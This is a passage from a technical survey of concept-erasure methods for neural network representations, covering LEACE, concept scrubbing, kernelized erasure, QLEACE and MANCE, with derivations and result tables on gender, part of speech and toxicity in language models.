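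The peak at layer 6 probably reflects the damage from removing nearly half the dimensions. Elazar and colleagues also used INLP in their original study, with 12 tags, but subtracted the effect of the random control. The largest remaining effect was also at layer 11.

### Concept scrubbing

Erasing a concept from one layer does not stop later layers from reconstructing it. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 part-of-speech tags from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy.

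*Concept scrubbing*, introduced in *LEACE*, therefore erases the concept at every layer. The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the first layer's input vectors for a large sample of text, and label each token with its part of speech.
2. Fit a LEACE eraser to these vectors and labels.
3. Apply the eraser to the vectors.
4. Pass the edited vectors through the layer to get the input to the next one.
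5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the last layer.

The order of fitting matters because each edit changes the input to every later layer. Take a concept with two values, and let $v$ be the difference between the group means at the second layer of the unedited model. An eraser $P$ fitted there satisfies $Pv = 0$. Adding an eraser at the first layer changes the difference at the second layer to a different vector $v'$. In general $Pv' \neq 0$, so a linear classifier could still detect the concept. Fitting the second eraser after applying the first removes $v'$ instead.

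The experiment used about 4.2 million tokens to fit the erasers and about the same number for testing. An automatic tagger supplied the part-of-speech labels. The experiment compared LEACE with full-rank SAL, which uses an orthogonal projection to remove the same covariance, and with random projections that removed the same number of directions.

The table gives the results in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower is better. The last column is for a predictor that ignores context and uses only the overall frequency of each token.

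| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

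### Missing information or damage from the edit

*LEACE* interprets these results as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. However, some of the increase must come from damage.

Pythia 12B had a loss of 3.20 bits per byte after scrubbing with LEACE, worse than the 2.66 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. The extra 0.54 bits must come from the model's frozen layers responding badly to vectors unlike those they received in training. Missing information cannot explain the gap, because a retrained output layer could ignore the hidden states and still reach 2.66.

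The gap between LEACE and SAL also supports this. As explained earlier, both erasers remove the same information from a given input, yet LLaMA 7B's loss was 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL. The inputs diverge after the first layer, which could explain some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from where each method puts the edited vectors. *LEACE* concludes that using SAL alone would have overestimated the models' reliance on part of speech. The LEACE method may also overestimate it, though by less.

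The random control is inconclusive because it matches the number of directions removed but not necessarily the size of the edit. Removing 17 random directions from a 768-dimensional vector removes only 2.2% of its variance on average, and the directions that separate nouns from verbs may contain much more.

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares erasure with random edits of the same size. In layer 11 of BERT, erasing negation with LEACE shrank the distance between minimally different pairs of inputs by 9.9%, while the random edits shrank it by 0.1%. Erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy on a behavioural test from 59% to 45.7%.

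### What later layers can still use

Erasure can also *underestimate* how much a model relies on a concept, because nonlinear layers can use information that a linear eraser leaves behind. LEACE would leave the earlier four-cluster example unchanged, because its group means are already equal. But two ordinary neural network units can compute

$$\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) + \max(0,\, -x_1 - x_2) = |x_1 + x_2|,$$

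which is 2 for the clusters at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, where $Z=1$, and 0 for the other two. After this step, a linear classifier can predict $Z$ perfectly.

Attention gives the model another way to recover an erased concept, because it combines the hidden states of different tokens. Concept scrubbing removes each word's part of speech from that word's own vector, but the vectors of neighbouring words may still contain clues to it. Scrubbing every layer removes any linear trace of the concept that reaches the next eraser, but a layer can still use the information in its own computation before that eraser is applied.

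An edit can still affect a model after the erased concept returns. In the astronomy model described earlier, the concept returned within one attention step. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* also measured how well a linear probe could predict redshift, which indicates a galaxy's distance. The probe's score was 0.105 lower immediately after the edit and still 0.054 lower at the end of the encoder, compared with 0.011 lower there after a control edit.

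*What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) studies a network that classifies particle jets. When nonlinear layers follow the erasure, the paper treats the loss in accuracy after LEACE as a lower bound on how much the network relies on the erased concept. It counts an erasure as complete only if a new linear probe scores at most 0.02 above chance on held-out data. But the loss is a true lower bound only if the edit does no other damage.

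### What erasure has found in language models

In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) used concept scrubbing to study how a small transformer handles new sentence structures. They trained it to translate English into Japanese on sentences such as "The child broke a cup on the table", where "on the table" describes the direct object. They then tested it on sentences where such a phrase describes the indirect object, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat".

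The full model translated 47.0% of the new sentences correctly. Kumon and Yanaka switched off some of its weights and found a smaller network inside it that reached 91.4%. Removing all information about where phrases begin and end reduced this network's accuracy to almost zero. Removing only the information about phrases that describe indirect objects reduced accuracy much less, even though a network that applied the grammatical rules consistently should have failed completely. They concluded that the network partly relied on a shortcut that did not use this grammatical structure.

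They also tested whether the erasure damaged other information by checking if a linear classifier could still translate individual content words, which requires no grammar. After they removed phrase boundaries, the share of sentences with every content word correct fell only from 90.1% to 88.8% in the full model, and from 88.0% to 81.2% in another of the smaller networks.

The check for remaining grammatical information was less convincing. In almost all cases, a linear probe labelled every word correctly in 0% of sentences, but a probe can fail this strict test and still label many individual words correctly.

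An erasure experiment can also rule out a proposed cause of bad behaviour. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) investigates why a language model performs below chance on a forced-choice task at one stage of training. One hypothesis was that the errors came from a direction in the hidden states that encodes whether a name has appeared before. Removing that direction should then have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell from 31.7% to 29.0%, and to 23.0% when the researchers subtracted four times as much. In one control, they refitted the direction with randomly shuffled labels, to check for effects of the fitting procedure as well as the size of the edit.

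Some concepts, such as gender, have no natural "absent" state. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for methods that explain language models' predictions, measures a concept's effect as the change in predictions after LEACE erases it. It uses this measure only for disease detection, where a symptom can be absent, and excludes concepts like gender. The LEACE formula works for gender, and swapping the labels gives the same eraser. But the edited vector represents neither a man nor a woman, so the change in predictions does not show what the model would have predicted for someone of the other gender.

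Researchers can also change a concept's value instead of removing the concept. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared both approaches in BERT, using sentences where a verb had to agree with its subject. The study measured how completely each edit changed the subject's number (singular or plural) and how little it affected the number of another noun. Edits that switched the value scored better overall at every layer than removal with INLP or R-LACE. The study did not test LEACE.

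### Edits outside the natural range

Editing a hidden state may shift it away from any state that the model computes for real text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found such shifts with several common editing methods. A shift is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. For example, if the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix $A$, adding a vector $u$ with $Au = 0$ has no effect. A shift can be misleading if it activates a part of the network that real inputs never activate.

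LEACE makes the smallest average edit, but it can still move vectors outside their natural range. In the earlier example $X = (Z+N,\, N)$, LEACE moved every point to $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$, where no original point lay. The orthogonal projection made a larger edit but moved every point to $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$, which were both original points. A later unit that responds only when the two coordinates are equal would be inactive on every original point and active on every point edited with LEACE.

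*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu, 2026) tested how often this happens by planting hidden pathways in pretrained language models. Edits optimised to produce a chosen answer often succeeded by activating these pathways. But in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on units operating outside their usual range. These edits replaced parts of hidden states rather than erasing concepts, so the rate for erasure could differ.

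A study can also check for such effects directly. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares edited hidden states in Gemma 3 with the natural variation between inputs. The same edits at a neighbouring token moved the hidden states about as far from their original values but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption could not explain the result.

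### Steering and LEACE

*Steering* changes a model's behaviour by editing its hidden states along a concept direction while it generates text or images. Mean projection, a common way to suppress a concept, removes the component along $s$, the difference between the group means scaled to length one. *MidSteer* proves that this is equivalent to LEACE for centred and whitened data, but hidden states are generally neither. If their mean is $\mu$, mean projection also shifts that mean, which adds $(s \cdot \mu)^2$ to the mean squared change in the hidden states.

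*MidSteer* also extends LEACE from erasing a concept to replacing it with another. Let $v_1$ be the covariance of the hidden states with the concept to replace, and $v_2$ their covariance with the new one. The smallest affine edit that gives the first concept the covariance of the second uses the matrix

$$P = I + \frac{(v_2 - v_1)\, v_1^\top \Sigma^{-1}}{v_1^\top \Sigma^{-1} v_1}.$$

Multiplying by $v_1$ gives $Pv_1 = v_2$, and setting $v_2 = 0$ gives LEACE.

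In one test, the researchers tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat helpful instead of toxic. The table shows the results at the highest strength reported. The last column is a score out of 10 for how well the model could still write about unrelated subjects.

| Edit | Toxicity | Unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.371 | 8.46 |
| Ordinary steering | 0.380 | 3.11 |
| LEACE adapted for switching | 0.346 | 8.47 |
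| MidSteer | 0.281 | 8.48 |

Ordinary steering did considerable damage without reducing toxicity. The other two methods, which account for the covariance of the hidden states, did almost no damage by this measure.

### MANCE: staying close to natural representations

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, propose keeping every edit close to representations that occur naturally. They assume that these lie near a *manifold*, a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, and that edits along this surface do less damage to other concepts. The method repeats the following steps 60 times:

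1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept, retraining it every eight rounds. For each vector, compute the direction $g$, of length one, along which the network's prediction changes fastest.
2. Find the nearest natural representations. Use principal component analysis to find the main directions in which they vary, the columns of a matrix $B$, and put the amount of variation along each in a diagonal matrix $S$.
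3. Compute $B S B^\top g$. This keeps only the part of $g$ that lies along the local surface and gives more weight to directions in which natural representations vary more.
4. Move the vector along this direction by at most a tenth of its average distance to those neighbours.

Before the repeated steps, the full version, MANCE++, applies LEACE to equalise the group means and then removes the two directions in which the groups' covariances differ most.

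Avitan and colleagues tested the method on vectors from the middle layers of 13 language models. They erased gender, safety or sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), which gave 39 combinations of model and concept. For each combination, they also measured accuracy on a control task, such as predicting profession after erasing gender.

The table shows how far a new neural network's accuracy exceeded that of always predicting the majority class. Each average includes only the combinations where control accuracy fell by at most three percentage points.

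| Method | Remaining leakage, percentage points | Combinations included |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 39 |
| LEACE followed by MANCE | 1.0 | 39 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 37 |
| MANCE++ without the manifold constraint | 9.8 | 30 |

LEACE was already enough to erase sycophancy, so the improvement came from gender and safety.

The last row of the table suggests that staying near the manifold helps, but the version tested there also replaced the separate limit on how far each vector could move with a single step size for all vectors. Some of the extra leakage and damage could therefore come from steps that were too large for some vectors and too small for others.

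MANCE is also much slower than LEACE, taking about eight minutes instead of four seconds in one comparison, and it must search for natural neighbours again for every new input. Avitan and colleagues measured leakage and damage with classifiers trained on the edited vectors, so their results do not show whether a language model continuing from these vectors would predict text better than after LEACE.

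## Erasing a concept in a kernel feature space

Suppose one group's representations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and another group's lie evenly around a circle of radius 2 with the same centre. Both groups have the same mean, so LEACE leaves every vector unchanged, yet distance from the centre reveals the group. Researchers have tried to remove such patterns by mapping the vectors into a larger space, where some curved boundaries become flat, and applying a linear eraser there. This can stop classifiers that use the same mapping from recovering the concept. In experiments on gender, however, most other nonlinear classifiers still predicted it with about 90% accuracy or more.

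### Kernels and feature maps

A linear classifier cannot square its inputs, but it can use squares that someone has already computed. With the centre of the circles at the origin, let

$$\phi(x) = \big(x_1^2,\; \sqrt{2}\,x_1x_2,\; x_2^2\big).$$

The first and third coordinates add up to the squared distance from the centre, which is 1 on the inner circle and 4 on the outer one. A linear classifier with weights $(1, 0, 1)$ and a threshold of 2.5 therefore separates the groups perfectly. The function $\phi$ is a *feature map*, and its outputs lie in a *feature space*.

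The factor $\sqrt{2}$ makes inner products in the feature space easy to compute:

$$\phi(x)\cdot\phi(y) = x_1^2y_1^2 + 2x_1x_2y_1y_2 + x_2^2y_2^2 = (x \cdot y)^2 .$$

For $x = (1,2)$ and $y = (3,1)$, the ordinary inner product is 5, so the inner product of the features is $5^2 = 25$. A *kernel* is a function, such as $\kappa(x,y) = (x\cdot y)^2$, that gives the inner product of the features directly from the original vectors. A word embedding with 300 coordinates has 45,451 features of degree two or less, but computing their inner product with a kernel takes little more work than one ordinary inner product.

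The experiments below use several kernels. The *polynomial* kernel $(\gamma\, x \cdot y + \alpha)^d$ covers products of up to $d$ coordinates. The *RBF* kernel, $\exp(-\gamma \lVert x-y \rVert^2)$, depends on the distance between two points and has an infinite-dimensional feature space. The *Laplace* kernel is similar, but its distance is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. According to Mercer's theorem, which *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) cites, every continuous kernel on a closed and bounded set is an inner product under some feature map.

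Each vector $\theta$ in the feature space defines a function of the original input, $f(x) = \langle \theta, \phi(x) \rangle$. The space of these functions is the *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS). In the circles example, $\theta = (1,0,1)$ gives the squared distance from the centre. A linear classifier in the RKHS can therefore have a curved boundary in the original space.

### The erasure game in feature space

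In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues apply the R-LACE game between a classifier and a projection to the features instead of the original vectors. The projection removes one direction $w$ from the feature space, and the classifier has weights $\theta$:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{w}\; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\big(z_n,\, \langle \theta,\, P_w\,\phi(x_n)\rangle\big), \qquad P_w\,\phi(x) = \phi(x) - \frac{\langle w, \phi(x)\rangle}{\langle w, w\rangle}\, w .$$

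Both $w$ and $\theta$ may have infinitely many coordinates, so a computer cannot store them directly. The solution is to write each as a weighted sum of the training examples' features, $w = \sum_n \alpha_n \phi(x_n)$ and $\theta = \sum_n \beta_n \phi(x_n)$. Let $K$ be the $N \times N$ *Gram matrix*, which contains the kernel value for every pair of training examples, and let $k(x)$ be the list of kernel values between $x$ and each training example. The classifier's score is then

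$$\langle \theta,\, P_w\,\phi(x)\rangle = \beta^\top k(x) - \frac{\big(\alpha^\top k(x)\big)\big(\beta^\top K \alpha\big)}{\alpha^\top K \alpha}.$$

The features themselves have dropped out, because the game uses them only through inner products. What remains is to choose $2N$ ordinary numbers.

According to the paper, computing the objective once takes on the order of $N^4$ operations, because the formula uses a separate $N \times N$ matrix for each pair of examples. For the 7,350 training words in the main experiment, that is about $3 \times 10^{15}$ operations. Grouping the terms as above reduces the number of operations to order $N^2$, because each of those matrices is the product of two vectors. The game would still be non-convex, so gradient steps could get stuck at a poor solution.

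Ravfogel and colleagues address both cost and convexity with the *Nyström approximation*, which replaces the full feature space with a smaller one. It compares each input with $L$ reference points, called landmarks. If $K_L$ is the Gram matrix of the landmarks and $k_L(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and each landmark, then

$$\kappa(x,y) \approx k_L(x)^\top K_L^{+}\, k_L(y).$$

The right-hand side is an inner product between two ordinary vectors, $\tilde\phi(x) = (K_L^{+})^{1/2}k_L(x)$ and $\tilde\phi(y)$. The approximation is exact when either point is a landmark. With $L = 1{,}024$ landmarks, each word has 1,024 approximate features, and R-LACE can run on them unmodified.

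### Returning to the original space

The game produces an edited vector in the feature space, but a profession classifier or a language model takes a vector in the original space as input. Using the edited vector therefore requires a *pre-image*, a point $x'$ in the original space whose features match the edited ones.

An exact pre-image often does not exist. In the circles example, the first and third features of any real point add up to its squared distance from the centre. Removing the direction $(1,0,1)$ makes this sum zero for every edited vector, but only the centre has a squared distance of zero.

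Ravfogel and colleagues therefore train a neural network $f$ to find approximate pre-images. It has two hidden layers and minimises

$$\big\lVert P\tilde\phi(x) - \tilde\phi(f(x)) \big\rVert^2 + \big\lVert (I-P)\,\tilde\phi(f(x)) \big\rVert^2 .$$

The first term makes the features of the output match the edited features. The second penalises any component left along the removed direction. The network adds its result to the original vector, so it only has to learn the change.

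### Erasing gender from GloVe embeddings

The experiment tested what Ravfogel and colleagues call the *exhaustive RKHS hypothesis*, that a single kernel can capture everything the vectors contain about gender. If the hypothesis is true, erasing gender in that kernel's feature space would stop every nonlinear classifier from predicting gender.

The experiment used GloVe embeddings of 15,000 words, scaled to length one. Words were ranked along the direction from "she" to "he", and the 7,500 at each end formed the two classes. The labels were therefore a linear function of the vectors, and before erasure, classifiers with every kernel predicted them with over 99% accuracy.

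The table shows how accurately new classifiers, trained on the pre-images after erasure, predicted gender, averaged over four runs and, for most kernels, several settings. Chance accuracy is about 50%. The second column is for a classifier with the same kernel and settings as the eraser. The other columns are for classifiers with fixed settings that differ from the eraser's, except for the linear kernel, which has no settings to vary.

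| Kernel used for erasure | Same kernel and settings | Polynomial | RBF | Linear | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 96% | 54% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 96% | 55% | 97% |
| RBF | 69% | 98% | 96% | 59% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 96% | 61% | 97% |

The erasers gave some protection against the kernel they used, but almost none against other nonlinear classifiers. A neural network with one hidden layer predicted gender with 97% accuracy whichever kernel the eraser used. Combining several kernels, with equal or learned weights, did not help against the network either.

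Erasure with the linear kernel worked as well against these classifiers as erasure with any nonlinear kernel, so the extra features gave no general protection. Against linear classifiers, the RBF and Laplace erasers did slightly worse than the linear one.

One classifier, with a *sigmoid* kernel $\tanh(0.01\, x \cdot y)$, stayed at 49% after every kind of erasure. This is weak evidence of protection, because for vectors of length one that kernel is almost exactly $0.01\, x \cdot y$, so the classifier was probably a heavily regularised linear one.

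### What the edit cost

The edits did little damage. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, the embeddings' similarity scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.400 before erasure and between 0.387 and 0.396 afterwards. In a separate test on BERT vectors of biographies, erasing gender with the RBF kernel reduced the accuracy of predicting professions from 76.93% to 74.19%.

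These small side effects are less impressive given that a small network can still predict gender with 97% accuracy after erasure. The eraser has left most of the gender information in place, along with much of whatever else depends on the same features.

Ravfogel and colleagues also measured bias with the *Word Embedding Association Test*, which compares how closely male and female first names are associated with two sets of words, such as the names of scientific and artistic fields. The score for those fields fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 with the polynomial, RBF and linear kernels, and to 0.71 with the Laplace kernel. In two similar tests, one on careers and family and the other on mathematics and art, the association also fell by about half with every kernel.

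The test uses the cosine similarity between words, and a linear edit is apparently enough to reduce the differences it detects. A researcher who relied on this score alone would conclude that erasure had worked equally well in every case, and would miss that a neural network could still predict gender almost perfectly.

### Why equal means in feature space are not enough

The circles show how erasure can fail even when every step is exact. On a circle of radius $r$, the mean of the features is $(r^2/2,\, 0,\, r^2/2)$. The difference between the two groups' means therefore lies along $(1,0,1)$, and removing that direction gives

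$$P\phi(x) = \left(\tfrac{x_1^2 - x_2^2}{2},\;\; \sqrt2\,x_1x_2,\;\; \tfrac{x_2^2 - x_1^2}{2}\right).$$

Both groups now have a mean of zero, so no linear predictor in the feature space can do better than a constant under a convex loss. But if the original point was at angle $t$, its squared length after the edit is

$$\lVert P\phi(x)\rVert^2 = \tfrac12 r^4\cos^2 2t + \tfrac12 r^4 \sin^2 2t = \tfrac12 r^4 .$$

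The edited vector has length $r^2/\sqrt2$, which is 0.71 for one group and 2.83 for the other. The edited features therefore form two circles with the same centre, and distance from the centre again reveals the group. The outer circle's radius was twice the inner circle's before the edit and is four times the inner circle's after it.

Another degree-2 feature map would expose this difference. Another projection would equalise the means again but leave two more circles, with radii in a ratio of 16 to 1, so repeating the procedure never removes the concept.

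The problem does not depend on how R-LACE searches for a projection. *LEACE* proves that a projection stops every linear predictor in the feature space from predicting the concept only if it equalises the feature means. An orthogonal projection that removes a single direction can do this only by removing the difference between the means. So even a perfect solution to R-LACE's game would leave the two circles above.

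Akbari and colleagues explain more generally that linear erasure in a feature space protects only against linear classifiers in that space, and a different kernel can detect nonlinear patterns among the same features. Zero covariance implies independence for jointly Gaussian variables, so such erasure would guarantee full independence only if the features were approximately Gaussian, and two concentric circles are far from Gaussian.

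The circles do have a perfect eraser, $r(x) = x/\lVert x \rVert$, which moves every point to the unit circle and preserves its angle. The groups then have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. This eraser is nonlinear in the original space, but it is not a projection in the degree-2 feature space, so the kernel method could not find it.

### Errors from the approximations

The Nyström and pre-image steps both introduce errors. After erasure, a linear classifier in the approximate feature space predicted gender with 50.59% accuracy, compared with 50.58% for always guessing the more common label, so the game had succeeded. But after the pre-image step, classifiers with the same kernel averaged 59% to 75% accuracy for the three nonlinear kernels in the table. This extra leakage must come from the two approximations, since the new classifiers used the exact kernel and took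 approximate pre-images as input.

The averages hide large differences between settings, as this table of same-kernel accuracy shows.

| Kernel | Smallest $\gamma$ | Middle $\gamma$ | Largest $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, $d=3$, $\alpha=1$ | 49% | 65% | 92% |
| RBF | 49% | 68% | 89% |
| Laplace | 62% | 77% | 88% |

The values of $\gamma$ were 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 for the polynomial kernel and 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 for the other two. With small values, the polynomial and RBF kernels are nearly linear. For vectors of length one, the RBF kernel equals

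$$e^{-2\gamma}\left(1 + 2\gamma\,(x\cdot y) + 2\gamma^2 (x\cdot y)^2 + \dots\right),$$

so its quadratic term has only $\gamma$ times the weight of its linear term. The best results may therefore say more about the weakness of the classifier than about the strength of the erasure.

This could also explain why one polynomial kernel did not protect against another. With $\gamma = 0.05$, $\alpha = 1$ and $d = 2$, the quadratic term has one-fortieth the weight of the linear term. In the polynomial kernel used for the other attack, $(0.5\,x\cdot y + 0.3)^3$, the quadratic term has about 1.7 times the weight of the linear term. A regularised classifier can use a heavily weighted feature much more easily than a lightly weighted one.

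The pre-image network reproduced the edited features with a relative error of 1.81% on average and 7.94% at most. These errors could still be large relative to the gender information, which may account for only a small part of a feature vector. With an RBF kernel and $\gamma = 0.1$, two words with perpendicular embeddings have a kernel value of 0.82, compared with 1 for identical words, so most of each feature vector's length is common to all words.

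In the circles example, the pre-image step undoes the erasure completely. For a point $x$, the network's loss is lowest at $x/\sqrt3$, so the best possible network would shrink both circles by the same factor, to radii of 0.58 and 1.15. A classifier with the same degree-2 kernel could then separate the groups as easily as before the erasure.

Approximation errors do not fully explain the GloVe results, however. With $\gamma = 0.05$, all six polynomial erasers held the same-kernel classifier to 49%, so the two approximations had left nothing that this classifier could use. A polynomial classifier with other settings still reached 98%, and the neural network 97%. Ravfogel and colleagues note that they could not test other kernels without first computing pre-images, so the experiment cannot fully separate the causes.

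### Kernel SAL

Shao and colleagues developed *kSAL*, a kernel version of spectral attribute removal. It removes the directions in feature space that covary most with the concept, without solving a game or computing a pre-image.

These directions come from the Gram matrices alone. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose columns are the features of the $n$ training examples, let $K_X = \Phi^\top\Phi$, and let $K_Z$ be the Gram matrix of the labels. The directions that SAL removes are eigenvectors of $\Phi K_Z \Phi^\top$, which may be infinitely large. But if $a$ is an eigenvector of the $n \times n$ matrix $K_Z K_X$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then

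$$\big(\Phi K_Z \Phi^\top\big)\,\Phi a = \Phi\, K_Z K_X\, a = \lambda\, \Phi a ,$$

so $\Phi a$ is the required direction.

For a binary concept with labels $z$ centred at zero, $K_Z = zz^\top$ and $a = z$. The direction $\Phi z$ is then the difference between the groups' feature means, up to a constant factor. Kernel SAL with one direction is therefore mean projection in the feature space, as in the circles example, and has the same weakness.

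Shao and colleagues tested it on GloVe embeddings, using the same kernel for the eraser and the classifier.

| Kernel | Before erasure | One direction removed | Two directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 100% | 50.2% |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 44.5% |
| RBF | 95.7% | 86.3% | 50.2% |

As with linear SAL, uncentred data would explain why removing one direction was not enough. Centring the original vectors would not fix this for the nonlinear kernels, because a feature such as $x_1^2$ is never negative, so its mean is positive. Removing two directions makes both groups' feature means zero, and therefore equal.

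Nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender after linear SAL had removed 30 directions. The kernel version is clearly better against a classifier with a matching kernel, but this experiment did not test it against classifiers with other kernels. Akbari and colleagues later tested earlier methods, including kernel SAL, on frozen BERT vectors without task labels. The best of these methods still left gender accuracy 8 percentage points above chance.

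Kernel SAL returns edited features rather than vectors in the original space. This avoids pre-image errors, but any later classifier has to be trained on the new features, and a language model cannot continue its computation from them. The method is also slow. Shao and colleagues used only 15,000 training examples per task because of limited computing power, and the kernel experiments still took about five hours. Linear SAL took less than a second on much larger samples.

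The effect on fairness depended on the kernel. With the polynomial kernel, removing two directions left profession accuracy at 77% and reduced the true-positive-rate gap from 0.33 to 0.25. With the RBF kernel, accuracy rose from 61% to 68%, but the gap also rose, from 0.23 to 0.31. Shao and colleagues suggest that the RBF classifier had been overfitting and that removing directions acted as a form of pruning.

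### Matching covariances as well as means

In a degree-2 feature space, which contains each coordinate $x_i$ and each product $x_ix_j$, groups have equal means exactly when they have equal means and equal covariance matrices in the original space. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, prove the corresponding theorem for polynomial predictors of any degree $N$. If every category has the same average for all products of up to $N$ coordinates, no polynomial predictor of degree $N$ can do better than a constant under any convex loss. Conversely, if no such predictor does better than a constant under cross-entropy, these averages must be equal.

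The proof is the same as for *LEACE*, because a polynomial is a linear function of products of coordinates. Quirke and Belrose use the degree-2 case to derive *quadratic LEACE*, or QLEACE, which edits the original vectors directly and so avoids the pre-image problem. For a category with mean $\mu_i$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$, the edit is

$$r_i(x) = \mu^* + A_i(x - \mu_i), \qquad A_i = \Sigma_i^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_i^{1/2}\,\Sigma^*\,\Sigma_i^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_i^{-1/2}.$$

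It gives every category the same mean $\mu^*$ and covariance $\Sigma^*$. The mean squared change is smallest when $\mu^*$ is the overall mean and $\Sigma^*$ satisfies

$$\Sigma^* = \sum_i p_i \big(\Sigma^{*1/2}\,\Sigma_i\,\Sigma^{*1/2}\big)^{1/2},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of examples in category $i$. An iterative algorithm solves this equation.

If the two circles contain equal numbers of examples, QLEACE erases the concept perfectly. The inner circle has covariance $\tfrac12 I$ and the outer one has $2I$. The formula multiplies vectors on the inner circle by 1.5 and those on the outer circle by 0.75, so both end up with a radius of 1.5.

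*Representation Surgery* (2024), a paper on steering, also matches covariances, but it transforms one group to match the other instead of moving both to an intermediate covariance. In the circles example, this would double the inner circle's radius and leave the outer circle unchanged. The mean squared change would be 0.5, compared with 0.25 for QLEACE.

### When quadratic erasure backfires

QLEACE uses a different transformation for each category, so it needs the true label of every vector it edits. Like oracle LEACE, it can therefore add information about the concept. Suppose the representation is a single number and the groups are the same size. In group A, the number is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. In group B, it is $0$ half the time, $1$ a quarter of the time, and $-1$ a quarter of the time. The best guess of the group from the original number is right 75% of the time.

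Groups A and B have equal means but variances of 1 and 0.5. QLEACE equalises the variances by shrinking group A's values to $\pm 0.85$ and stretching group B's non-zero values to $\pm 1.21$. No quadratic predictor can now beat a constant predictor under a convex loss, but the groups no longer share any values, so a decision tree can identify the group every time.

Quirke and Belrose observed this with images. They erased the class, such as "ship", from each image, then trained new networks to predict it from the edited images. The table shows how hard the classes were to learn from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after each pixel value was standardised. The score is the area under a curve of loss against the amount of training data, so a higher score means slower learning.

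| Network | No edit | LEACE | QLEACE | Label-free version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 | 8.94 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 | 6.83 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 | 4.92 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 | 8.67 |

LEACE made the classes harder to learn for every network. QLEACE made them even harder to learn for the two simpler networks, but much easier for ConvNeXt V2, a modern image network. When the pixels were not standardised, both modern networks learned slowly from the QLEACE images at first. After about 16 passes through the data, their loss dropped sharply and ended below that of networks trained on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this *backfiring*.

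They also derived a version that applies the same transformation to every vector, so it cannot add information about the label. After applying LEACE, it repeatedly projects out the direction in which some class's covariance differs most from the average, which removes only part of the quadratic information. Surprisingly, in most of their experiments, the classes were easier to learn after this edit than after LEACE alone, possibly because removing the directions with the most variance also helped training.

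The circles show how little an affine eraser can do without labels. To equalise the covariances, a matrix $P$ must satisfy

$$P\big(2I - \tfrac12 I\big)P^\top = \tfrac32\, PP^\top = 0,$$

and the only solution is $P = 0$. The covariances differ equally in every direction, so the eraser has to remove every direction.

Real representations can be more favourable, because the covariances may differ mainly in a few directions. Avitan and colleagues tested the first stage of MANCE++ on its own. This stage removes two such directions after LEACE. Under the same three-point limit on lost control accuracy as before, it left an average leakage of 8.9 points, compared with 18.6 for LEACE alone. It brought the network to within half a point of chance in 16 of the 38 combinations of model and concept that met this limit, while LEACE did so in 5 of 39.

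Quirke and Belrose advise caution with all the quadratic methods they tested, but they found LEACE reliable for making a concept harder to learn.

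## Making the whole distribution independent of the concept

An eraser that works in one kernel's feature space can leave the concept readable by other classifiers. Several newer methods instead aim for full statistical independence, meaning that the erased vectors have the same distribution in every category and no classifier can do better than guessing. The best of these methods bring most tested classifiers close to chance. There is no proof that any of their trained erasers reaches independence, and statistical tests can still detect traces of the concept.

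### Measuring dependence with HSIC

If the erased vectors of women and men have the same distribution, a vector gives no evidence about gender to any classifier. Linear guardedness requires only equal means, which the two concentric circles already have. He and colleagues use the term *distributional erasure* for methods that aim for independence.

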